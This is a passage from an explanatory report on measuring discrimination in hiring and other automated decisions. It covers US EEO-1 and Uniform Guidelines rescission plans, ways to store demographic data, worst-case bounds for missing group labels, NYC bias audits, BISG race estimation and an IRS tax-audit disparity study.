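The EEOC's other main objection is that the reports may encourage discrimination. An employer that sees an imbalance may fear enforcement and favour some groups to correct it. If the reports show no imbalance, the employer may wrongly assume it has complied with the law. Restricting access to the data does not answer this objection, because the employer's leaders would still see the totals.

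As evidence, the EEOC cites lawsuits such as *Duvall v. Novant Health* (2024). An appeals court found that a jury could reasonably conclude that the company had fired a white male executive because of his race or sex, during an effort to diversify its leadership. The case shows that employers can misuse demographic goals, but not that a federal form caused the dismissal. The company could have counted its executives without one.

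Seyfarth's *EEOC Votes 2-1 to Advance Proposal Rescinding EEO-1 and Related Reports* (2026) reports that Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who cast the dissenting vote, argued that there was no evidence that reporting causes employers to discriminate. She said the data reveal patterns that individual charges do not, and help the agency decide which complaints deserve a wider investigation. Two prominent employer groups also said there was little evidence that companies had used the data for quotas. A researcher could test the EEOC's claim that the reports encourage discrimination by comparing private employers just above and just below the 100-worker reporting threshold. If the claim is correct, discrimination should be more common just above the threshold.

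The EEOC also objects to the burden on employers. In its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026), it estimates that the EEO-1 takes employers about 5.2 million hours and costs them $273 million a year. That averages about 48 hours and $2,500 for each of the 110,000 employers it expects to file. Sixteen of the 22 witnesses at a hearing on 11 August opposed the proposal, and opponents stressed that the burden was fairly low and the data valuable, as DirectEmployers (2026) reported.

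Ending the reports would not require employers to stop collecting the data. Paretti and colleagues note that several states, including California and Illinois, have their own reporting requirements. A Colorado law requires certain employers with at least 100 workers to file data in the EEO-1 format from July 2027, whatever the federal government does. These state reports will help investigators compare workforces, but most cover employees, so they will not replace records of rejected applicants.

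#### The plans for the Uniform Guidelines

The EEOC has divided its withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines into two rulemakings. One would rescind the interpretive parts, including the four-fifths rule and the advice on validating tests, and the other would rescind the record-keeping provisions. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) found no explanation in the agenda for treating them differently. A likely reason is that Title VII lets the EEOC make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so it may regard the interpretive parts as guidance that it can withdraw without public comment.

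| Rule | Last confirmed step | Effect on records |
|---|---|---|
| EEO-1 and related reports | Comments on the proposal closed on 24 August 2026 | Duties continue until a final rule takes effect |
| Uniform Guidelines, interpretive parts | Planned as a final rule for November 2026, effective January 2027; a rescission of the hiring guidelines went to White House review in October | Would remove the official method of analysis, not the data |
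| Uniform Guidelines, record-keeping | Planned as a proposal for July 2026, with public comment to follow | Would end the federal duty to keep applicants' race and sex data |
| Federal government's own hiring | References to the Guidelines removed from 31 July 2026 | Does not bind private employers |
| Contractors' version of the Guidelines | Rescinded from 26 October 2026 | Contractors still fall under the EEOC's version |

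Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* said the rescission under White House review covers guidelines that help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination. That description fits the interpretive parts better than the record-keeping rules. White House review usually comes shortly before publication, but National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) warns that agenda dates often slip and an agency can still change or abandon a plan.

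Other agencies moved faster. The federal personnel office, OPM (2026), removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. OFCCP, the Labor Department's contractor agency, rescinded its copy (*Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, 2026). It also stopped requiring contractors to ask applicants and employees about disability (Littler, *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability*, 2026). Employers may find those answers especially hard to replace, because US law generally forbids them to ask applicants about disabilities before making a job offer.

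Some data may already be missing because the EEOC did not open its website for 2025 workforce data in May 2026 as expected. House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats (2026) accused it of failing to carry out a collection that its own regulations still require. According to National Law Review, the EEOC has continued to obtain demographic data through enforcement and to penalise employers that lack it. An employer that stops collecting demographic data now could therefore break a rule still in force and lose evidence for its own defence.

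### Four ways to keep the data

#### A separate store

The simplest design gives each applicant a random code. The recruitment database stores the code with the score and result, while a compliance team stores the same code with the applicant's answers about race and sex in a separate file that recruiters cannot open. Years later, an investigator can join the two files, calculate selection rates for any month, vacancy or model version, and check a suspicious label against the original questionnaire. This is the most useful design for an investigation, but the employer controls both files and can lose, alter or delete either.

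#### A trusted third party

An employer can instead have applicants send their demographic answers directly to an outside body, such as a university or an auditor. The employer later sends the outside body a list of applicant codes and results, and the outside body returns only totals. Applicants may trust this arrangement more, and an employer facing a lawsuit cannot secretly change the answers.

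The custodian must refuse questions that would together reveal one person's data. If the employer asks how many of 50 applicants are disabled, then asks again about the same group without Maria Garcia, the difference reveals whether she is disabled. The contract should also specify who gets the data if the custodian closes. In the EU, a company that relies on the AI Act's permission would struggle to use this design, because the Act forbids giving other parties access to the data.

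#### Encrypted computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a total without any of them seeing the individual answers. Suppose a 1 means that an applicant belongs to group B and a 0 means that they do not. The applicant's device splits the answer into two random-looking numbers whose sum, after dropping any hundreds, is the answer. It sends one number to each of two servers. Three successful applicants might be stored like this:

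| Applicant | Answer | Server 1 holds | Server 2 holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Second | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Third | 1 | 15 | 86 |
| Total, dropping hundreds | 2 | 34 | 68 |

Each server adds up its own column and reveals only the total. The two totals, 34 and 68, add up to 102, and dropping the hundred leaves 2, the number of successful applicants from group B. Neither server can learn any applicant's answer from its own numbers. Real systems use a limit much larger than 100 so that the count always stays below it.

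The method has uses beyond counting. In *Blind Justice* (2018), Niki Kilbertus and colleagues showed how to use it to train a model under fairness constraints, and to check the model, while the sensitive data stayed encrypted. In 2022 Meta announced a survey of Instagram users' race and ethnicity in which an outside firm would collect the answers and several institutions would each hold part of the data.

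An investigator can use this data years later if every server still has its numbers and every operator agrees to help. If one server deletes its half, the other half is useless. The investigator also cannot look up an individual's label, which protects applicants but makes errors harder to find. For example, if a faulty form recorded every blank answer as 0, the totals would be wrong but might look normal.

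#### Aggregates from a statistics office

Some countries already hold suitable data in population registers. An organisation can send its national statistics office a list of people and their results, and the office can match the list to the register and return totals for each group. Statistics Netherlands has offered large employers a similar service that reports the make-up of their workforce by origin.

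This design needs no questionnaire, so it avoids the problem of people who decline to answer. An investigator can also request totals for decisions made long ago, as long as the organisation kept names or other identifiers with the results. But registers record facts such as where a person and their parents were born, which may not match the group in the complaint. The office will also withhold small totals, so it cannot help much with a vacancy that attracted 12 people. Countries without such registers cannot offer the service in this form.

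| Way of keeping the data | Rates for a period or version nobody thought to check | Check one person's label | What would destroy the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate store | Yes | Yes | The employer deletes the answers or the codes |
| Trusted third party | Yes, if the custodian agrees | Only the custodian can | The custodian closes, or the contract ends without a transfer |
| Encrypted computation | Yes, if all the servers take part | No | One server loses its half |
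| Statistics office | Yes, if the group is large enough | No | The organisation deletes the identifiers |

All four still depend on the decision records, because no custodian can calculate a rate for a model version that the organisation never recorded.

An employer could also use these designs in sequence, keeping coded answers in a separate store until the deadline for complaints has safely passed, then deleting them and saving only the totals. It should break those totals down by model version and pass mark, because a single yearly figure would hide a change of model.

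## What can be concluded when group data is partly missing

Some applicants leave demographic questions blank, and organisations lose some of the answers they collect. An investigator may therefore know everyone's result but only some people's demographic groups. The conclusions an investigator can draw depend on why the rest of the group data is missing.

### Why the labels are missing

With complete records, the employer in the earlier example advanced 180 of 600 applicants from group A and 88 of 400 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.73. Suppose that some labels disappear and the investigator calculates the rates from the rest:

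| Who loses their label | Group A's apparent rate | Group B's apparent rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half of all applicants | 90 of 300 (30%) | 44 of 200 (22%) | 0.73 |
| Half of group B, regardless of result | 180 of 600 (30%) | 44 of 200 (22%) | 0.73 |
| Half of rejected applicants, regardless of group | 180 of 390 (46%) | 88 of 244 (36%) | 0.78 |
| Half of group B's rejected applicants | 180 of 600 (30%) | 88 of 244 (36%) | 1.20 |

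In the first case, the labels are what statisticians call "missing completely at random". The ratio is right on average, but less precise because it is calculated from fewer people.

In the third case, the investigator can correct the ratio. All 268 successful applicants have labels in the records but only half of the 732 rejected ones do, so counting each labelled rejection twice restores the ratio to 0.73. Statisticians call this "missing at random", a confusing name which means that a label's chance of being missing depends only on facts still in the records.

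In the second and fourth cases, the chance of losing a label depends on the label itself, which statisticians call "missing not at random". This does not distort the ratio if successful and rejected members of group B lose their labels equally often, but if only rejected members lose them, group B appears to do better than group A. The records would show that the 156 unlabelled people were all rejected, but not that they all came from group B.

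Analysts often drop people without group labels, perhaps without noticing that this assumes the unlabelled people in each group advanced at the same rate as the labelled ones. The records can't confirm this assumption, because nobody knows which group the unlabelled people belong to.

Running an analysis with and without the unlabelled people is a useful but limited check. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes an audit of software that helps decide whether health insurance will cover a treatment. Anterior compared error rates between groups, first with "Unknown" as a demographic category and then without those records. The results for sex, age and socioeconomic status were consistent, while those for race and ethnicity became more variable because fewer records remained. Consistent results are reassuring, but both analyses could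 be wrong in the same way if the unlabelled people differ from the others.

*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage, while limiting the data available to the auditor. The researchers' summary, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), reports that incomplete data raised the risk of understating disparities, and concludes that a worrying disparity deserves attention even if the data are imperfect. An investigator still cannot assume that a particular ratio understates the problem, because this is a tendency in two case studies, and their incomplete data included missing variables as well as missing people.

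### Calculating the worst case

An investigator who does not know why labels are missing can still work out how high or low the impact ratio could be. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants have no label:

| | Assessed | Advanced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, labelled | 480 | 144 | 30.0% |
| Group B, labelled | 320 | 74 | 23.1% |
| Unlabelled | 200 | 50 | 25.0% |

Dropping the unlabelled people gives a ratio of 23.1 ÷ 30.0, or 0.77. The worst-case bounds are the lowest and highest ratios that any assignment of the 200 people to the two groups could produce. Adding a successful person to a group raises its rate, and adding an unsuccessful person lowers it. To find the lowest ratio, the investigator therefore assigns all 50 successful people to group A and all 150 unsuccessful people to group B:

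- Group A's rate is (144 + 50) ÷ (480 + 50) = 194 ÷ 530 = 36.6%.
- Group B's rate is 74 ÷ (320 + 150) = 74 ÷ 470 = 15.7%.
- The ratio is 15.7 ÷ 36.6 = 0.43.

The opposite assignment gives the highest ratio:

- Group A's rate is 144 ÷ (480 + 150) = 144 ÷ 630 = 22.9%.
- Group B's rate is (74 + 50) ÷ (320 + 50) = 124 ÷ 370 = 33.5%.
- The ratio is 33.5 ÷ 22.9 = 1.47.

These calculations always divide group B's rate by group A's, so a ratio above 1 means that group A did worse.

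The range narrows if the investigator knows how many applicants each group had in total, perhaps from a compliance report that outlived the individual answers. If group A had 600 applicants and group B had 400, then 120 of the unlabelled people belong to A and 80 to B. The investigator can no longer assign all 150 unsuccessful people to one group:

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
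| Lowest: all 50 successes belong to A | 194 of 600 (32.3%) | 74 of 400 (18.5%) | 0.57 |
| Highest: all 50 successes belong to B | 144 of 600 (24.0%) | 124 of 400 (31.0%) | 1.29 |

The bounds account for the missing labels but not for chance. Among the labelled people alone, the gap is about 2.1 standard errors, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.61 to 0.98, but this interval does not account for the missing labels. An investigator who wants to draw conclusions about the system's general behaviour, and not only about these 1,000 people, has to allow for both chance and the missing labels.

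### New York City's bias audits

Published audits in New York City show how common missing group data is. Since July 2023, employers there have had to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring and promotion tools, post a summary online and notify candidates. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that tests for disparate impact. The law takes its demographic categories from the federal EEO-1 report, so the city may need to write its own list if the EEOC ends that report.

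Local Law 144 does not set a minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although it may face a claim under discrimination law. If a tool produces scores, the auditor compares how many people in each group scored above the median, whatever pass mark the employer uses. Because the impact ratio can change with the pass mark, as shown earlier, a result at the median may be a poor guide to the employer's actual decisions.

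#### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits*, presented at the FAccT conference in June 2025, examines every such audit that Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues could find up to early November 2024. The team, from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, found 116 audits in 44 reports. The city had no central collection, so they spent hundreds of hours searching employers' and auditors' websites. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the team saved permanent copies.

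They then designed a common schema for the incompatible records described earlier, with one row for each result for each group. They used software to extract tables from PDFs and copied by hand what the software could not read, then checked every entry against the original. When a published selection rate did not match the published counts, they left the rate unchanged and noted the error.

About 83% of the audits reported that race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most of them. Even without counting those applicants, 53% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together.

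To see how much the unlabelled applicants could affect the results, Gerchick and colleagues calculated a range for each group by assuming that all of these applicants belonged to it and that either all or none of them had succeeded. They divided the resulting rates by the highest reported rate for any group. On this basis, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. If the unlabelled applicants were instead split among the groups in the same proportions as the labelled ones, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures are percentages of ratios, not of audits or applicants, and include ratios that were already below 0.8.

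Their method is simpler than the calculation above and gives a different range. Applied to the 1,000 applicants, it would work like this for group B:

- If none of the 200 succeeded, the rate is 74 ÷ 520 = 14.2%, and the ratio is 14.2 ÷ 30 = 0.47.
- If all 200 succeeded, the rate is 274 ÷ 520 = 52.7%, and the ratio is 52.7 ÷ 30 = 1.76.

The true worst case is lower, at 0.43, because the unlabelled people could also raise group A's rate. The upper figure is much too high, because only 50 of the 200 advanced. But the city's law does not require auditors to publish unlabelled applicants' results, so an outsider usually could not do this more exact calculation. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require this information. An employer that has everyone's results could provide it without asking anyone for more information.

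The audits had other weaknesses besides missing labels. Auditors may pool data from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In at least one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, so the audit contained no evidence about how the tool treats anyone.

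#### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the department.

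*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) lists the small number of complaints the department received among the Comptroller's findings. The misrouted calls may help explain why there were so few, and rejected applicants may also not know that software assessed them. Either way, the small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers complied.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division, and that it now treats algorithmic decisions as a priority. Stricter enforcement could produce more audits, which would matter for research as well as compliance. Employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools, and those with the worst results may be the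 least likely to publish, so the 116 audits are probably not a representative sample of hiring tools in the city.

### Separating missing labels from ordinary noise

An audit's conclusions can change for reasons other than missing labels. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured this using US census survey data and four tasks, such as predicting a person's income or employment. Each simulated audit compared five ways of training or adjusting a model and recommended one based on its accuracy and the disparities it produced.

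Tomar repeated the audits with some race and sex labels hidden. Some versions kept a random 80%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 20% or 10% of the labels, or none. Others kept labels four times as often for the largest group as for everyone else. Across all versions, the recommendation differed from the one with complete labels 37.3% of the time.

Tomar also compared audits that had all their labels and differed only in their random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. These audits gave different recommendations 53.8% of the time, so losing labels changed the recommendation less often than rerunning the audit with a different seed.

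In the audits with no labels, recommendations changed 43.7% of the time when Tomar counted identical models as one. Without labels, some of the five methods produced identical models, and the program chose between them alphabetically. Counting those models separately gave a figure of 60.2%, which made these audits seem to be an exception.

Tomar acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. Changing the seed also changed which people's records the audit used, but hiding labels did not. Rerunning the audit on the same records would probably have changed fewer recommendations, so some of the missing-label results might have exceeded the baseline.

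The experiment also provides little evidence about whether an investigator can measure a disparity with incomplete labels. Tomar hid labels only from the methods that used them to adjust the model, and kept the complete set for measuring disparities and choosing a recommendation. An investigator looking into past decisions usually lacks the labels needed to measure the disparity. The more useful lesson is that, before attributing a change to missing data, an auditor should report how much the result varies for other reasons.

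Tomar turns this lesson into a disclosure standard with nine fields:

| Field | What the audit should report |
|---|---|
| Candidate set | Every method it could have recommended |
| Criterion and margin | The rule for choosing, including how much accuracy it would give up and how it broke ties |
| Equivalence class | Which methods gave identical predictions |
| Seed floor | How much the result changes between reruns with complete labels |
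| Realised availability | How many labels it had, and how many people were unknown |
| Missingness mechanism | Whether labels were missing at random or more often for some groups, and which groups lost them |
| Intersectional gaps | Disparities between combined groups, such as Black women and white men, as well as by race and sex separately |
| Worst-group accuracy | How accurate the model is for the group it serves worst, compared with everyone |
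| Worst-cell identity | Which combined group is worst off, and how often that changes between reruns |

The first three fields matter when an auditor is choosing between models, but not when an investigator is studying one that an employer has already used. Availability and mechanism matter in both cases. The mechanism is the hardest field to complete honestly because an auditor often cannot know it. "Unknown, but applicants answered the questions before they heard their result" would be a more useful entry than an unsupported "random".

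New York's rules already require audits to report the number of people whose group is unknown and the results for combined groups. Neither those rules nor Tomar's nine-field standard requires worst-case bounds, although an auditor could calculate them from the same records. Tomar has not yet tested whether the standard helps the regulators and other readers it is meant for.

### Whether worst-case bounds are too wide to use

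A range of 0.43 to 1.47 is compatible with a severe disadvantage for group B, equal treatment, or a substantial disadvantage for group A. A critic could reasonably say that no conclusion can be drawn from it.

Experiments partly support this objection. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) studied a harder case, in which an organisation has no group labels. They combined its data with a public dataset, such as a census, that shared one variable, such as occupation, and calculated the range of impact ratios consistent with both. In 25,000 simulated cases, the range always contained the true ratio, but it was 1.8 wide on average. A range that wide would rarely show whether the ratio was above or below 0.8.

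The midpoint of a wide range is not a safe substitute. In the same simulations, the average of the possible ratios was almost exactly right when averaged across all cases, but the errors in individual cases had a standard deviation of 0.41. An investigator has only one case, so they can't rely on errors cancelling out over thousands of others.

Sometimes, however, a range is narrow enough or far enough from the threshold to answer the question. When Ramineni and colleagues applied their method to a real US census dataset, every possible ratio was below 0.8. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) argue in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that a narrow range can establish a disparity without untestable assumptions, and that a wide range is also useful because it shows when not to draw conclusions from the data.

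Kallus and colleagues also show that added assumptions can narrow the range. The advantage over simply dropping the unlabelled people is that everyone can see what the investigator assumed and how much it changed the answer. For the 1,000 applicants, the investigator could publish this table:

| Assumption about the 200 unlabelled people | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 1.47 |
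| The group totals are 600 and 400 | 0.57 | 1.29 |
| Also, in each group, their selection rate is within 10 percentage points of the labelled members' rate | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| The same, but within 5 points | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| In each group, their selection rate equals the labelled members' rate | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The complete records gave a ratio of 0.73, which is inside the first three ranges but outside the last two. A narrower range is more useful only if the assumption behind it is true, and the 5-point assumption is false here, though it seems modest. Among the 80 unlabelled members of group B, 14 advanced (17.5%), compared with 23.1% of the labelled members.

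An investigator can also work out what would have to be true to overturn the conclusion. With the group totals known, group B did at least as well as group A only if 34 or more of the 50 unlabelled successes came from group B. Group B's unlabelled members would then have advanced at a rate of at least 42.5% and group A's at no more than 13.3%, whereas group A did better among labelled people. This reversal is possible, but an employer that relies on it should be able to suggest a reason for it. Only 20 of the unlabelled successes would need to come from group B to raise the ratio above 0.8, so the investigator should be more confident that a disparity exists than that it breaches the four-fifths rule.

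The investigator may not need to find all 200 missing labels. If the group totals are known, the ratio depends only on the groups of the 50 people among them who were successful, and these people are the easiest to contact. Suppose 40 of them reply, 29 from group A and 11 from group B. Even if the other ten all belong to the same group, the ratio must be between 0.70 and 0.82, regardless of why they did not reply.

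## Estimating group membership after the fact

An investigator who cannot reach the applicants with missing labels may still have their names and addresses. The investigator can use these to make a proxy estimate, the probability that a person belongs to a particular group. In the United States, researchers and regulators often estimate race and ethnicity with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines evidence from a person's surname and address.

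### From a surname and an address to a probability

BISG multiplies two numbers for each group:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(group | surname) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. P(area | group) is the share of all the group's members who live in that area, which differs from the group's share of the area's residents. Investigators can get both from US census tables.

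Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. Suppose also that 2 in every 10,000 members of group A live in her neighbourhood, compared with 8 in every 10,000 members of group B.

- Group A: 0.6 × 0.0002 = 0.00012
- Group B: 0.4 × 0.0008 = 0.00032

The products add up to 0.00044. Dividing each by that total gives a 27% probability that she belongs to group A and a 73% probability that she belongs to group B. Group A was more likely based on her surname alone, but group B became more likely once her address was included.

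The multiplication assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live, which is often untrue. Recent immigrants may share certain surnames and settle in certain districts, while longer-established members of the same group live elsewhere. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) also points out that the census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files omit many of their rarer names. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which adapts BISG for LinkedIn's members, cites evidence that BISG works less well for younger people, possibly because it relies on census data from 2010.

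Applicants also differ from residents. If members of group B were only half as likely as their neighbours from group A to apply for this job, the applicant's odds of belonging to B would halve, and the probability would fall from 73% to 57%. An investigator can detect this error by asking a sample of applicants which group they belong to and checking whether about 73% of those with a 73% estimate belong to B.

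### Turning probabilities into a disparity

Investigators commonly calculate a disparity from these probabilities in one of two ways. They can assign each person to their most likely group, usually leaving out people whose highest probability is below a threshold such as 80%. Or they can weight people by probability, so that the applicant counts as 0.73 of a person in group B and 0.27 of a person in group A.

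*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows why the two methods disagree. In its example, a lender serves two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The richer one has 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and the poorer one has the reverse. The investigator knows these proportions and who got a loan, but not anyone's group. The table gives the gap between the groups' approval rates, in percentage points, under four lending policies. The top two come from the paper, and the other two apply the same arithmetic to different approval rates.

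| Lending policy | Approved in richer area (A / B) | Approved in poorer area (A / B) | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only income matters | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours B over neighbours from A | 70% / 80% | 20% / 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Favours A over neighbours from B | 80% / 60% | 40% / 20% | 36 | 48 | 19 |
| Favours A and ignores income | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% | 20 | 8 | 3 |

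When only income matters, the likeliest-group method labels everyone in the richer area as A and everyone in the poorer area as B. This puts 30 successful members of B in group A and 30 unsuccessful members of A in group B, so the gap grows from 40 points to 100. Weighting gives the correct approval rates in this case, 70% and 30%, because it counts each successful person as 0.7 of A and 0.3 of B.

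The weighted estimate of the disparity is correct if the probabilities are accurate and people with the same surname and address have the same chance of success whatever their group. It is too high when the disadvantaged group does better than its neighbours and too low when the group does worse. Weighting therefore tends to understate the disparity when a lender treats neighbours differently because of their race, which may be what an investigator is looking for.

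The likeliest-group estimate has two sources of error, which can reinforce or offset each other. It tends to exaggerate a disparity when success rates vary with the racial make-up of neighbourhoods, as they do when decisions are based on income. Unequal treatment of neighbours can make the estimate too high or too low. In the bottom row, where the neighbourhoods do not differ, the estimate is less than half the true gap.

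Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their race. They estimated race from the applicant's neighbourhood alone, because the public data omit names. The likeliest-group method overestimated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting underestimated them. Raising the first method's threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants it left out from 6.5% to 63%, and generally increased the overestimate. Low thresholds did better here only when opposite errors happened to cancel out, so they are not necessarily safer.

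The true disparity can lie outside the range between the two estimates. In the table, both are too high when the lender favours B over its neighbours, and both are too low when it favours A and ignores income. Kallus and colleagues proved more generally that, without strong assumptions, names and addresses can only narrow the size of a disparity to a range, however many records there are. This range is like the worst-case bounds for missing labels.

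Investigators who want a single estimate of a disparity have to choose an assumption they can defend. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proposes a method, BIRDiE, which assumes that surnames are unrelated to the result among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the other recorded traits. This assumption can hold even when a lender treats neighbours of different races differently, which the weighted estimate does not allow for. It could fail if a hiring model takes applicants' names as input and an unusual surname itself affects the result.

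### Racial disparities in US tax audits

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, found a way to use these errors. They wanted to know whether the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The IRS does not record race, so they could not compare audit rates directly.

The team, which included IRS and Treasury staff, had data on about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. They estimated each taxpayer's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names. For location, they used census block groups, which typically contain 600 to 3,000 people. About 27% of returns lacked a usable first name, surname or location, and for those they used the information that was available.

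They then calculated the disparity in two ways. The first was the weighted estimate. For the second, they fitted a straight line relating the audit rate to the estimated probability of being Black, and took the difference between the line's values at probabilities of 0 and 1. This linear estimate is correct if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability are no more likely to be audited.

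To find out which way each estimate was wrong, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter register, where people state their own race. Among taxpayers with the same estimated probability, the IRS had audited more of those who called themselves Black, so the weighted estimate was too low. Among taxpayers of the same race, it had audited more of those with a higher estimated probability, so the linear estimate was too high. The true disparity should therefore lie between them:

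- The weighted estimate was 0.81 percentage points, with audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others.
- The linear estimate was 1.34 percentage points.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The bounds of Kallus and colleagues need fewer assumptions, but they were too wide to show which group faced more audits. The narrower range therefore depends heavily on the voter data, and North Carolina may not represent the country. But the researchers got similar results when they used six other states' registers, and when they estimated race from location alone.

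#### The cause

Much of the disparity came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes. The IRS audits EITC claimants more often than other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but this explains only part of the disparity. Among claimants alone, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. It chose most of these returns automatically, without using race.

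An ordinary audit reveals errors only on the returns the IRS chose to examine. Elzayn and colleagues therefore turned to nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which gave them a picture of errors on all kinds of returns. They took the EITC claimants among them and simulated several rules for deciding whom to audit, keeping the overall audit rate at the actual 1.45%:

| Rule for choosing EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
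|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of refundable credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Refundable credits, such as the EITC, can produce a payment even for someone who owes no tax. A rule that targets overclaimed credits mostly selects people who claimed a child they were not entitled to, an error that was more common on Black taxpayers' returns. A rule that targets all unpaid tax selects more people who hid large business incomes, and they were disproportionately not Black. The researchers concluded that the disparity among claimants arose largely because the IRS chose to pursue overclaimed credits. They could not publish the IRS's selection rules, which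 are confidential, but the simulation that targeted predicted overclaims came close to the actual audit rates.

This finding is stronger than a disparity alone because it identifies a practice and an alternative to it. The alternative would also have found more unpaid tax, although each audit would have cost more. Employers rarely have data comparable to the random audits, because they don't hire random samples of applicants to see how they perform.

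#### What the IRS did next

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that the agency was "deeply concerned" by the findings. In September the IRS (2023) told Wyden that its own work had broadly confirmed them. The agency had already changed how its risk score used information on where children live. It promised fewer audits of refundable credits by mail, and planned to try two new selection methods and publish the results.

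The Treasury's tax inspectorate, TIGTA, reviewed progress in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The division responsible for most EITC audits started 86,521 that year, down 53% from 183,607. One pilot, aimed at business expenses, began in August 2024. The other, a machine-learning model to replace existing eligibility checks, was due to start in fiscal year 2025. Neither had produced results by the time of the report, and the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to define measures and to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year, using the same kind of name-and-address estimates.

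Doing fewer EITC audits should narrow the overall gap in audit rates, measured in percentage points. It would not by itself change the ratio of Black claimants' audit rate to that of other claimants, which depends on whom the IRS chooses to audit.

The IRS also told TIGTA that gaps in data from outside sources had probably contributed to the disparity. These data often lacked parents' Social Security numbers, particularly those of Black and Hispanic fathers, which made it harder to confirm that their children qualified. The IRS has filled in many of these numbers with the Social Security Administration's help, but more remain missing for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white ones. In April 2024, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that when a taxpayer doesn't answer an audit letter, the IRS usually disallows the claim and counts the audit as one that found an error. Its research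 found that Black taxpayers were more likely not to respond. Since the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, unanswered letters could lead to more audits of the same people.

Progress at the IRS will be harder to judge because the agency has since lost thousands of auditors and other staff (CBS News, *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*). A smaller racial gap could reflect fewer audits instead of fairer selection. Hood (2026) reported in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still focused on the two ends of the income scale.

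### The Dutch student-finance audit

In the Netherlands, investigators began with surnames and later obtained official data. The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk score to help decide whom to check for false claims. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, describe how it worked. The score ran from 0 to 180 and depended on three facts:

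- **Type of education.** Vocational students scored higher than university students.
- **Age.** Younger students scored higher.
- **Distance from the parents' address.** Students who lived closer scored higher.

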